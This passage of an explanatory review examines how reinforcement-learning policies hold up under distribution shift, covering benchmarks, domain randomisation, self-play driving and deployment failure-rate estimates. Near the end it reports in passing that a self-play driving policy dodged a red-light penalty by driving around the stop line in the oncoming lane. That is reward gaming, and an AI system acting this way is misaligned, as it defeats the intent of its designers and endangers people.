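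They applied this to a team of five agents that manage a simulated power system. Replacing one or two of them with agents from another trained team caused little loss, while replacing three caused a large one. Replacing just one with an untrained agent caused an even larger loss. The number of replaced partners is therefore not enough to describe how severe such a shift is.

Fujimoto and colleagues handle shifts that arrive at unpredictable times by fitting a trend to the scores so far and forecasting the next 100 episodes, with a 99% prediction interval. They altered the images in Atari games to mislead the agents. Under constant attack, A2C generally lost no more performance than PPO and sometimes much less. Under occasional attacks, PPO's forecasts were generally higher, though the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. PPO also scores higher than A2C without attacks, so the ranking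 again depends on whether the experimenter measures the performance lost or the performance remaining.

A frozen policy that remembers nothing between episodes can't get better or worse by itself. If the probability of an attack stays the same, the policy's expected score is constant, and any trend in its past scores is noise that shouldn't be used to forecast future ones. A trend is informative when conditions are drifting, for example when a building gets busier each week, but the forecast then depends on the drift continuing.

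## Does a good score in training, or under one shift, predict the score under another?

Developers usually choose among trained policies by in-distribution score, because it is the easiest score to measure. This method works for a shifted setting only if the policies that do best in training also tend to do best after the shift, and training does not ensure this. For example, the crowd policies with and without a cap on their input slots scored exactly the same with 15 pedestrians but 84 points apart with 21.

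In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one it produces. The researchers studied supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models that differed only in such details scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently in stress tests.

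Underspecification differs from a fault in the training data. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought cancerous, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. Any model that fits those photographs as well as possible will use the marks, so every seed should show the same defect. If seeds agree in training but diverge after a shift, the problem is underspecification, because the training data left several solutions open. Testing several seeds is therefore useful for the spread of their shifted scores as well as the average. When the spread is wide, training more seeds and keeping one that passes may be enough, provided that a separate set of shifted settings confirms the choice.

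*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents trained with different random seeds did equally well in ordinary tests but differed in tests that separated an object's colour from its shape.

### When scores do move together

The two scores can be strongly related despite underspecification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong relationship for supervised image models. Across many architectures and training set sizes, models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy on shifted data. The relationship was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for one set of tissue images.

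If policies behaved in this way, a developer could predict the shifted score with a straight line:

shifted score = a + b · (in-distribution score) + e

where e is the part that differs between policies with the same in-distribution score. If e is independent of that score, the correlation between the two scores is

r = bσ_x / √(b²σ_x² + σ_e²)

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the in-distribution scores and σ_e that of e. Take b = 1 and σ_e = 10 points. Among policies of very mixed quality, with σ_x = 20, the correlation is 0.89. Among policies that have all nearly solved the training task, with σ_x = 2, it is 0.20, although the line is the same. Developers mostly choose among policies of the second sort. (Even a perfect correlation would only preserve the ranking. Every policy could still lose 40 points.)

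Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) measured this correlation in reinforcement learning on a large scale in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 11,520 policies to move a simulated robot finger with three joints, either to reach a cube or to push it to a target. Each policy received camera images through an encoder, a separately trained network that compresses each image into ten numbers. The encoders had trained on images of cubes in eight colours, and the policies then trained with only four of those colours.

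The researchers froze the policies and tested them first with the four other colours, then with colours that were also new to the encoder. Training reward correlated with reward in the first, milder test but not in the second. Rewards in the two tests correlated moderately with each other. Nearly all the reaching policies had almost perfect training scores, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect, but the same scores did predict reward in the milder test.

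Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to read the position of the cube and other facts from an encoder's output, then measured the networks' errors on images with unfamiliar colours. Encoders that did well on this test tended to produce policies that coped with unfamiliar colours. The test was crude, but it predicted performance under the shift better than a precise score measured without the shift. It also took far less compute, since training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much as training one of the small networks.

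### Fixed, random and extreme parameters

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) reports one of the first systematic comparisons of scores in training with scores under shift. It uses three versions of six simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop 20 metres. In the fixed version, physical parameters such as mass and friction never change. In the random version, the simulator draws each parameter from a range around its usual value before every episode. In the extreme version, it draws them from the bands just outside those ranges.

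The hopping robot's power setting, for instance, is 0.75 in the fixed version and between 0.60 and 0.90 in the random one. In the extreme version it is either between 0.40 and 0.60 or between 0.90 and 1.10. The robot's density and joint friction are also out of range in the extreme version, so that test can't show which of the three settings caused a failure.

They trained each algorithm on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested the frozen policies on 1,000 episodes. Their "interpolation" score is the success rate of policies trained and tested on the random version, which is an in-distribution score by the definitions used here. Their "extrapolation" score is the geometric mean of the success rates under three shifts: fixed to random, fixed to extreme and random to extreme. One low rate reduces a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean. For example, rates of 80%, 60% and 10% have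 an ordinary mean of 50% and a geometric mean of 36%.

Of the four methods, A2C and PPO are general-purpose algorithms. EPOpt and RL², each built on top of A2C or PPO, are designed to improve generalisation. EPOpt trains only on the episodes with the lowest returns, and RL² gives the policy a memory that carries over from one episode to the next. The table shows scores averaged over the six tasks and five runs.

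| Success (%) | Network | Fixed version | Random version | Under a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Plain | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | With memory | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Plain | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | With memory | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Plain | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | With memory | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Plain | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
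| EPOpt with PPO | With memory | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | With memory | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | With memory | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Across these ten averages, the correlation between success on the fixed version and success under a shift is 0.98, mostly because some algorithms never learned the task and so failed everywhere. Among the four rows above 75% on the fixed version, the correlation is 0.24. A2C and PPO with plain networks differ by 0.1 points on the fixed version and by 15 under a shift.

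The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the pole-balancing task, A2C with a plain network succeeded in every episode of the random version and scored 94% under a shift. In the hopping task, PPO with a plain network fell from 86% on the fixed version to 40% on the random version and 10% under a shift.

Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalise better than methods designed to generalise. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but largely because the specialised methods hadn't learned the original task. When a policy succeeds in only 2.5% of ordinary episodes, its score under a shift can't show whether the method helps generalisation. The one specialised combination that learned well, EPOpt with PPO and a plain network, beat the same PPO by 15 points on the random version and 11 under a shift. Its gains came in the three tasks with continuous actions,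 and it did worse than PPO in the others.

The limited number of training episodes may partly explain the poor results. EPOpt collects 100 episodes before each update, so 15,000 episodes allow only about 150 updates, and the last 50 updates use just the worst tenth of the episodes collected. The experiment therefore shows that such methods were hard to train with a fixed number of episodes, but not that concentrating on bad episodes is a mistake.

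A much larger comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. It trained policies with 6 standard algorithms and 14 designed for robustness, froze them and ran them under 220 altered conditions, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. The robust methods outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of shift and 5.1 points at the most severe, on a scale where two reference returns for each task are set at 0 and 100. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

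The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues count training an ordinary algorithm on randomly varied physics as a robust method, while Packer and colleagues counted it as ordinary training on the random version. Neither EPOpt nor RL² is among the 14 robust methods. The robust and standard groups also use different mixes of underlying algorithms, so some of the robust methods' lead may come from stronger underlying algorithms.

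### Different shifts, different winners

The 2023 results from RL-ViGen, which tested frozen policies, suggest that running one shift test instead of many is risky. The table gives success rates for a simulated robotic hand. Wibowo and colleagues compiled them and estimated the training figures from published graphs. The shifted columns use the benchmark's harder settings.

| Success (%) | Training | Changed colours | Changed camera view |
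|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | about 90 | 0 | 22 |
| SGQN | about 89 | 32 | 51 |
| PIE-G | about 86 | 60 | 16 |
| CURL | about 86 | 0.6 | 23 |
| SRM | about 67 | 37 | 13 |
| SVEA | about 51 | 23 | 9.9 |

The method with the best training score fails completely when the colours change. PIE-G scores clearly highest with new colours but comes fourth with a new camera view, and the rank correlation between scores under the two shifts is −0.26. Training scores predict results better for the new camera view (0.78) than for new colours (−0.38), but with only six methods, any of these correlations could be due to chance.

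The ranking of methods can also change as one kind of shift gets stronger. In the benchmark's tests with a Unitree walking robot, SGQN had a return of 332 and PIE-G 260 under milder changes to colours and lighting. Under stronger changes, SGQN fell to 131 and PIE-G to 224, so a developer who had tested only the milder changes would have picked the method that did worse under the stronger ones.

Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark from 2025, adds random noise at different points in the loop between policy and environment. Wibowo and colleagues list its results for a PPO policy that learned to run in a simulator without noise and earned a return of 5,751. With noise of standard deviation 0.10 on the frozen policy's observations, the return fell to 901. With the same amount of noise on its actions, it fell to 3,790. The two kinds of noise have no common scale, but a policy that copes with noisy motors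 can clearly still fail with noisy sensors. (Another result in the same set, a gain of 18% after training with noisy rewards, compares two different policies and isn't a shift test.)

The ranking also changed in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld experiments. In these, DQN, A2C and PPO kept learning after each shift, unlike the benchmark policies. The table gives average success rates over the last 50 episodes before each shift and the 150 episodes after it.

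| Success (%) | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 95.8 | 81.3 | 73.3 |
| After the agent's view moves by one cell | 44.0 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| After the obstacles begin to move | 80.4 | 58.5 | 45.8 |
| After the agent's starting side changes | 55.3 | 72.4 | 59.3 |
| After the network's outputs are rounded | 86.7 | 82.0 | 80.7 |
| After the rewards change | 74.7 | 62.6 | 67.9 |

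DQN had by far the highest score before the change. Afterwards, it still had the highest score in three cases but had the lowest in the other two. PPO had the lowest score beforehand and the highest after the view moved. The small differences may be due to chance, but the gap of more than 30 points between DQN and PPO reverses between the first two changes.

The shift a method was built for only partly predicts which shifts it will handle well. Chen and colleagues found that the best online method under disturbed observations was trained against an adversary that disturbs observations. The same method also led under disturbed actions, which it was not designed for. A method trained on varied physics led under changed physics and also when actions arrived late. Among methods that learn only from recorded data, the leader varied with the type of shift.

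Scores under single shifts also did not predict how far scores would fall under a combination. When Chen and colleagues applied several changes at once, their strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their normal scores, a larger drop than under any of the changes alone. Delay alone cut a hopping robot's score by about two thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its movement too late. Displacing the goal reduced the score of a robot arm pushing an object by about a quarter.

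The experimenter also can't judge how much a shift will hurt performance by how large it looks. Chen and colleagues also tested a robot policy that had learned to put a battery into a computer mouse from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Strong blur cut its performance to a third of normal. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, by the researchers' measure, but barely reduced performance.

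### Does varied training remove a weakness or move it?

If testing under one shift can't replace testing under the others, developers can try to train the policy on every condition they expect it to face. Domain randomisation does this in simulation by drawing parameters such as friction, mass or motor strength from ranges set by the designer before each training episode. The policy learns to maximise its average return over those ranges.

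Nothing else about the algorithm has to change. The method suits cases where the designer doesn't know a parameter's true value but can estimate its range. The drawback is that a single policy has to work for every value, and a movement that works on both ice and rubber may be slower than one suited to either.

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 computer-generated levels of four games: harvesting apples that regrow, navigating through traffic, Overcooked, and a team game of capture the flag. They then tested the agents, without further training, on 100 held-out levels. In all four games, training on more levels raised the held-out score, and the gap between scores on training and held-out levels nearly vanished at around 1,000 training levels.

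The capture-the-flag agents received Elo ratings, as used in chess, both on a level that every agent had trained on and on the held-out levels.

| Training levels | Rating on the shared training level | Rating on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

Training on more levels, up to 100, improved performance on both the shared level and the held-out levels. Agents trained only on the shared level were the weakest on it, perhaps because, as McKee and colleagues suggest, a single large level with rare rewards is hard to learn on. Beyond 100 levels, more variety improved performance on the held-out levels but reduced it on the shared level. Agents trained on 100 levels led those trained on 10,000 by 121 Elo points on the shared level and trailed them by 121 points on the held-out levels. A 121-point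 lead means winning about two games in three, since a lead of d Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the apple game, an agent earned the most reward when it had trained on few levels and its companions had trained on many. The companions had probably learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, and the agent ate the apples they left. Varied training partly benefited the other agents, so an experimenter who scored each agent by its own reward would have misjudged the value of that training.

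McKee and colleagues also varied the partners by training agents in populations of 1 to 8, or up to 16 in capture the flag. Behaviour was more diverse in larger populations, as measured by how often two agents would choose different actions in the same situation. Training in a larger population made no significant difference to rewards in the apple and traffic games, but it helped in Overcooked and capture the flag. In capture the flag, increasing the population from one agent to two raised the rating from 751 to 936, while increasing it from 8 to 16 raised the rating only from 1123 to 1145.

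The held-out levels in this study came from the same generators as the training levels, so the vanishing gap is an in-distribution result and doesn't show how agents would perform on levels the generators would never produce. In the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge, training on thousands of generated kitchens did not prepare agents for the five original ones. The number of levels matters less than whether the generator covers the features of the test levels.

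Varied training also can't teach a policy what the reward leaves out. When Chen and colleagues had a simulated arm open a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation performed as well as the best safe method, at 99.6%, but exceeded its joint-strain limit in every episode. The safe method, which had trained with a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes, stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

In most of these experiments, broad training let policies handle larger shifts, but their performance still fell beyond some point. For example, training with five marines instead of three fixed the weakness at five, but performance then dropped at seven. Packer and colleagues' A2C policies succeeded 77% of the time inside the random ranges and less often beyond them.

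Training on a wider range of conditions still helps, because a policy only needs to work where somebody will use it. The policy can then practise in conditions it would otherwise have to extrapolate to. If a robot has trained among 20 pedestrians and its building never holds more, it doesn't matter in practice that it would fail among 60.

The more parameters a robot depends on, the harder it is to ensure that real conditions fall inside every training range. Suppose there are ten independent parameters, and each has a 95% chance of lying within its range. The chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the designer widens every range until each chance is 99%, the combined chance rises to about 90%.

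A policy may also have had no practice with a combination of parameters that lies inside every training range. With uniform draws, each parameter falls in the outer fifth of its range in one episode in five, but all ten do so together in only about one episode in ten million. A robot that is unusually heavy, on an unusually slippery floor, with weak motors and seven other extreme parameter values, is within the training distribution but has almost certainly never come up. Deliberately drawing a share of the training episodes from such corners would give the policy practice there but leave fewer ordinary episodes.

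## How well do shift tests predict behaviour in deployment?

A severity sweep changes one parameter before the episode starts and then holds it fixed. In a working building, several conditions change together, often during a task. Some of them, such as sunlight on a laser scanner, may be missing from the simulator. People also react to the robot, so its behaviour affects the conditions it meets.

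Knott and colleagues argue that developers care about the average reward in deployment but never have the true deployment distribution beforehand, because deploying an agent changes the inputs it receives. They add that a trial with real users doesn't solve this problem, because many realistic tasks have a long tail of rare situations that the trial will miss but that will eventually occur in deployment.

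Even density can depend on the robot. By Little's law, a basic result about queues, the average number of people in an aisle is the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay. If one person enters every two seconds and takes 20 seconds to walk through, the aisle holds 10 people on average. If a hesitant robot slows everyone to 30 seconds, the average rises to 15, but a log made before the robot arrived would still show 10.

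The robot can also change how people move. Yao and colleagues trained their full crowd-navigation method in two versions of the simulator, one where pedestrians ignore the robot and one where they avoid it, and tested the policies in both.

| Success (%) | Trained with pedestrians who ignore it | Trained with pedestrians who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with pedestrians who ignore it | 96.9 | 50.5 |
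| Tested with pedestrians who avoid it | 99.9 | 99.1 |

The policy trained with considerate pedestrians loses 48.6 points when pedestrians stop making way. Difficulty accounts for only 2.1 of those points, and brittleness for the other 46.5. Nobody knows before deployment how many people will step aside for a robot, and the number may change as people get used to it.

The same experiment also shows a limit to the argument. The policy that trained with inconsiderate pedestrians does well in both versions, so its developers don't need to know the proportion of such pedestrians in advance. Developers can know a range that contains the deployment distribution without knowing the distribution exactly.

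Some conditions barely respond to the robot. Suppose a warehouse logged the position of every worker and forklift for a year before introducing one. The number of people on a shift, the width of the aisles and the delivery times depend on the building and its orders, so the log gives a fair estimate of their range and frequency. It can't show whether workers will cut in front of the robot or avoid its aisle. To find out, the warehouse can run the robot in a few aisles and compare the new traffic with the old log. The log also won't cover later changes, such as a new customer who doubles the orders.

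### Changes before and during an episode

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, separates static shifts from runtime shifts. A static shift, such as a bowl starting in an unusual place, turns a task T into φ(T; η), where the setting η stays fixed for the whole episode. A runtime shift, such as the bowl moving just as the arm reaches for it, turns T into φ(T; t, τ, η), which also depends on the time t and on everything that has happened so far, τ.

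The benchmark's developers tested 17 published policies on eight tasks, under 22 static and 20 runtime shifts. The policies learned mainly from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement, although one, RIPT-VLA, also had a stage of interactive post-training. The table shows seven of the 17 policies.

| Success (%) | No change | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
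| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

Across all 17 policies, the average loss is 32.1 points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime shifts, and only π0 does worse under runtime shifts. The two sets contain different faults, so this doesn't mean that changes during a task are easier to handle. The static set includes a lasting change to the timing of the robot's control, and 15 of the policies succeed at most 5% of the time under that change. Several of the runtime faults, such as a camera dropout, end on their own.

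A static sweep, which applies each change before the task starts, can overestimate or underestimate how well a policy handles the same change during the task. LingBot-VA succeeds 56.7% of the time when the place where an object has to go is moved before the start, and 29.2% when it moves during the task. But it succeeds only 6.3% of the time when the camera is displaced from the start, compared with 60.8% when the camera moves later. One likely reason is that the robot has already done part of the task by the time the camera moves. Some of these later movements are also temporary.

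The developers also tested whether policies make good use of new camera images after a change, by freezing the images just before it. When nothing else changed, Cosmos Policy completed 97.5% of the tasks with live images and 82.5% with images frozen at the point where an obstacle would otherwise appear. When an obstacle did appear in the arm's path, the policy completed only 9.0% with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones, so it did worse with images of the obstacle than with no new images.

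π0.5 learned to handle such obstacles after the developers trained it on another 1,600 demonstrations, half of them recorded under altered conditions in tasks outside the test set. Its success rate with obstacles in the path, averaged over the static and runtime versions, rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With a displaced camera, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

Success rates fell most when changes were combined, but these results are hard to interpret. Cosmos Policy succeeded 87.5% of the time when the fit between object and container changed, and 99.2% when the object's colour changed. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would succeed about 87% of the time with both. It succeeded 12.9% of the time, and the other four policies tested also scored between 9% and 13%.

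A policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never solved the other seven would score 12.5%. Five different policies scored so similarly that most of the combined tasks could have become impossible. In another combination, π0.5 succeeded 73.8% of the time, but only 19.8% with one of the two changes alone. The combined tests may therefore not have reproduced the single changes exactly. A reference policy trained on each combination would help settle both questions.

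### From the simulator to an outdoor terrace

Yao and colleagues also ran their policy on a real robot, without further training, on a terrace larger than 15 m by 20 m. The robot located people with a laser scanner that updated about six times a second, so someone walking at 1.4 m/s moved about 23 cm between scans. In one run, a person walked across the robot's path. The robot slowed, steered behind the person and got past about 2.5 seconds after detecting them.

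In another run, a person walked around the robot and then stood still. The circles marking the uncertainty in the robot's predictions were large at first but shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. So this part of the method adapted to a real person much as designed.

These were representative runs of a single method, and Yao and colleagues leave larger trials and comparisons with standard reinforcement-learning policies to future work. The runs show that the policy can work outdoors, but they can't confirm its ranking in simulation. In simulation, the full method led plain reinforcement learning by 13 points with faster pedestrians. If the real success rates matched the simulated ones, each policy would need about 140 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. (ZSC-Eval's comparison with human partners did test a ranking, but only for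 five algorithms in two kitchens.)

The simulated shifts changed only the pedestrians, but the real robot also had sensor problems. Yao and colleagues list missed detections and the scanner's sensitivity to light as limitations. A policy that handles fast pedestrians well can still hit one that its detector misses.

### A driving policy trained among copies of itself

The most favourable evidence for broad training comes from simulated driving. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, Gigaflow. The network drove 1.6 billion km and gained about 9,500 years of experience in under ten days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

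The simulator gave each copy its own size, handling and reward weights, so some drove cautiously and others were likely to run red lights. Each copy had access to its own settings but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers it couldn't predict. Up to 150 copies shared a map, and the simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored the eight maps.

The researchers then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best earlier specialist on each. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, a rate of 0.42%. The researchers reviewed all 187 collisions and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They attributed most of the rest to simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car or to scenarios that began with a collision.

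This is a real shift in maps, traffic and sensor noise, but the other drivers are only partly human. CARLA's cars follow hand-written rules. In nuPlan and Waymax, versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) control the traffic. In its standard form, the model sets each car's acceleration as

acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap it wants. In Waymax, the cars follow the recorded paths of human drivers, while in nuPlan they follow the centre of the lane. A human driver might wave the policy's car through, or learn that it always gives way and push in front of it. The formula leaves out both reactions, and the scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax last only 8 to 14 seconds.

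Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For that test they reduced the random disturbances, let the policy act more often and set every driver to put safety first. The Waymax scenarios total 98 to 171 hours, so the five avoidable collisions occurred roughly once every 20 to 34 hours. The figures differ by a factor of thousands because the first test used calm traffic among cautious copies of the policy, while the second used short, selected scenes. Neither figure is a failure rate for real roads, and the researchers say that claims about the physical world will require further work.

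A policy can perform perfectly with its own copies because they compensate for its mistakes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually hope to use them. In 63 tests, two copies approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it should give way. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead, which a human driver might not do.

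Sisask and colleagues' policies also scored only 17 to 30 out of 100 on the CARLA routes, where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained with much less driving experience and somewhat different rewards, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Sometimes the car avoided a red light by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the collision rates are still too high for real roads.

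More self-play doesn't necessarily help. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies trained with a simple reward almost never caused collisions among policies like themselves, but this did not carry over to IDM traffic, even after 100 billion training steps. According to the paper, Gigaflow's varied reward weights close much of this gap. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car among recorded and IDM-controlled traffic. Gigaflow's results therefore probably depend a lot on the variety of its drivers as well as on the amount of training.

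### Weighting a sweep by the expected conditions

To turn a sweep into an expected failure rate, the developers need to estimate how often each condition will occur:

expected failure rate = Σ w(c) · f(c)

where f(c) is the failure rate measured at condition c, and w(c) is the share of episodes expected to have that condition. Suppose a depot wants to use policy A from the invented density sweep. The depot has one forecast for an ordinary month and another for the weeks before a holiday, when more pallets stand on the floor.

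| Obstacles | Failure rate in the sweep | Share of crossings, ordinary month | Share of crossings, before a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4% | 60% | 20% |
| 24 | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 | 12% | 10% | 25% |
| 36 | 28% | 4% | 20% |
| 45 | 66% | 1% | 10% |
| **Expected failure rate** | | **6.9%** | **17.5%** |

With 200 crossings a day, the same policy would fail about 14 times a day in an ordinary month and 35 times a day before a holiday. The plain average of the five failure rates, 23.2%, would be correct only if all five densities were equally common.

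The predicted failure rate is sensitive to the rare, crowded days. If the ordinary forecast assigns 14 obstacles to 5% of crossings that will actually have 45, the true failure rate will be 3.1 percentage points higher than predicted. If another 2% of crossings have more than 45 obstacles, which is beyond the tested range, they add between 0 and 2 percentage points, depending on how often the policy fails there.

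Better weights w(c) can't correct a wrong f(c). f(c) could be wrong because the sweep used randomly scattered cylinders, while pallets may stand in rows, and someone may move one while the robot is crossing. If the robot affects the density, w(c) also depends on the policy.

Even without a reliable forecast, the depot can use the sweep to set an operating range. Suppose it lets the robot cross only when there are 30 obstacles or fewer. In an ordinary month, the robot would refuse 5% of crossings and fail in 5.4% of the rest. Before a holiday, it would refuse 30% and fail in 7.6% of the rest. The two failure rates are much closer with this limit, so the decision depends less on the forecast, although staff would do more of the work before a holiday.

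The limit works only if the robot can count obstacles reliably, so the depot has to check those counts. It should also record how each failure happens and compare it with the failures seen in the sweep. After a few weeks, the depot can replace the forecast with its own log and recalculate the failure rate from the same sweep. If the log shows new kinds of failure or obstacles that move during a crossing, the developers need to run new tests.
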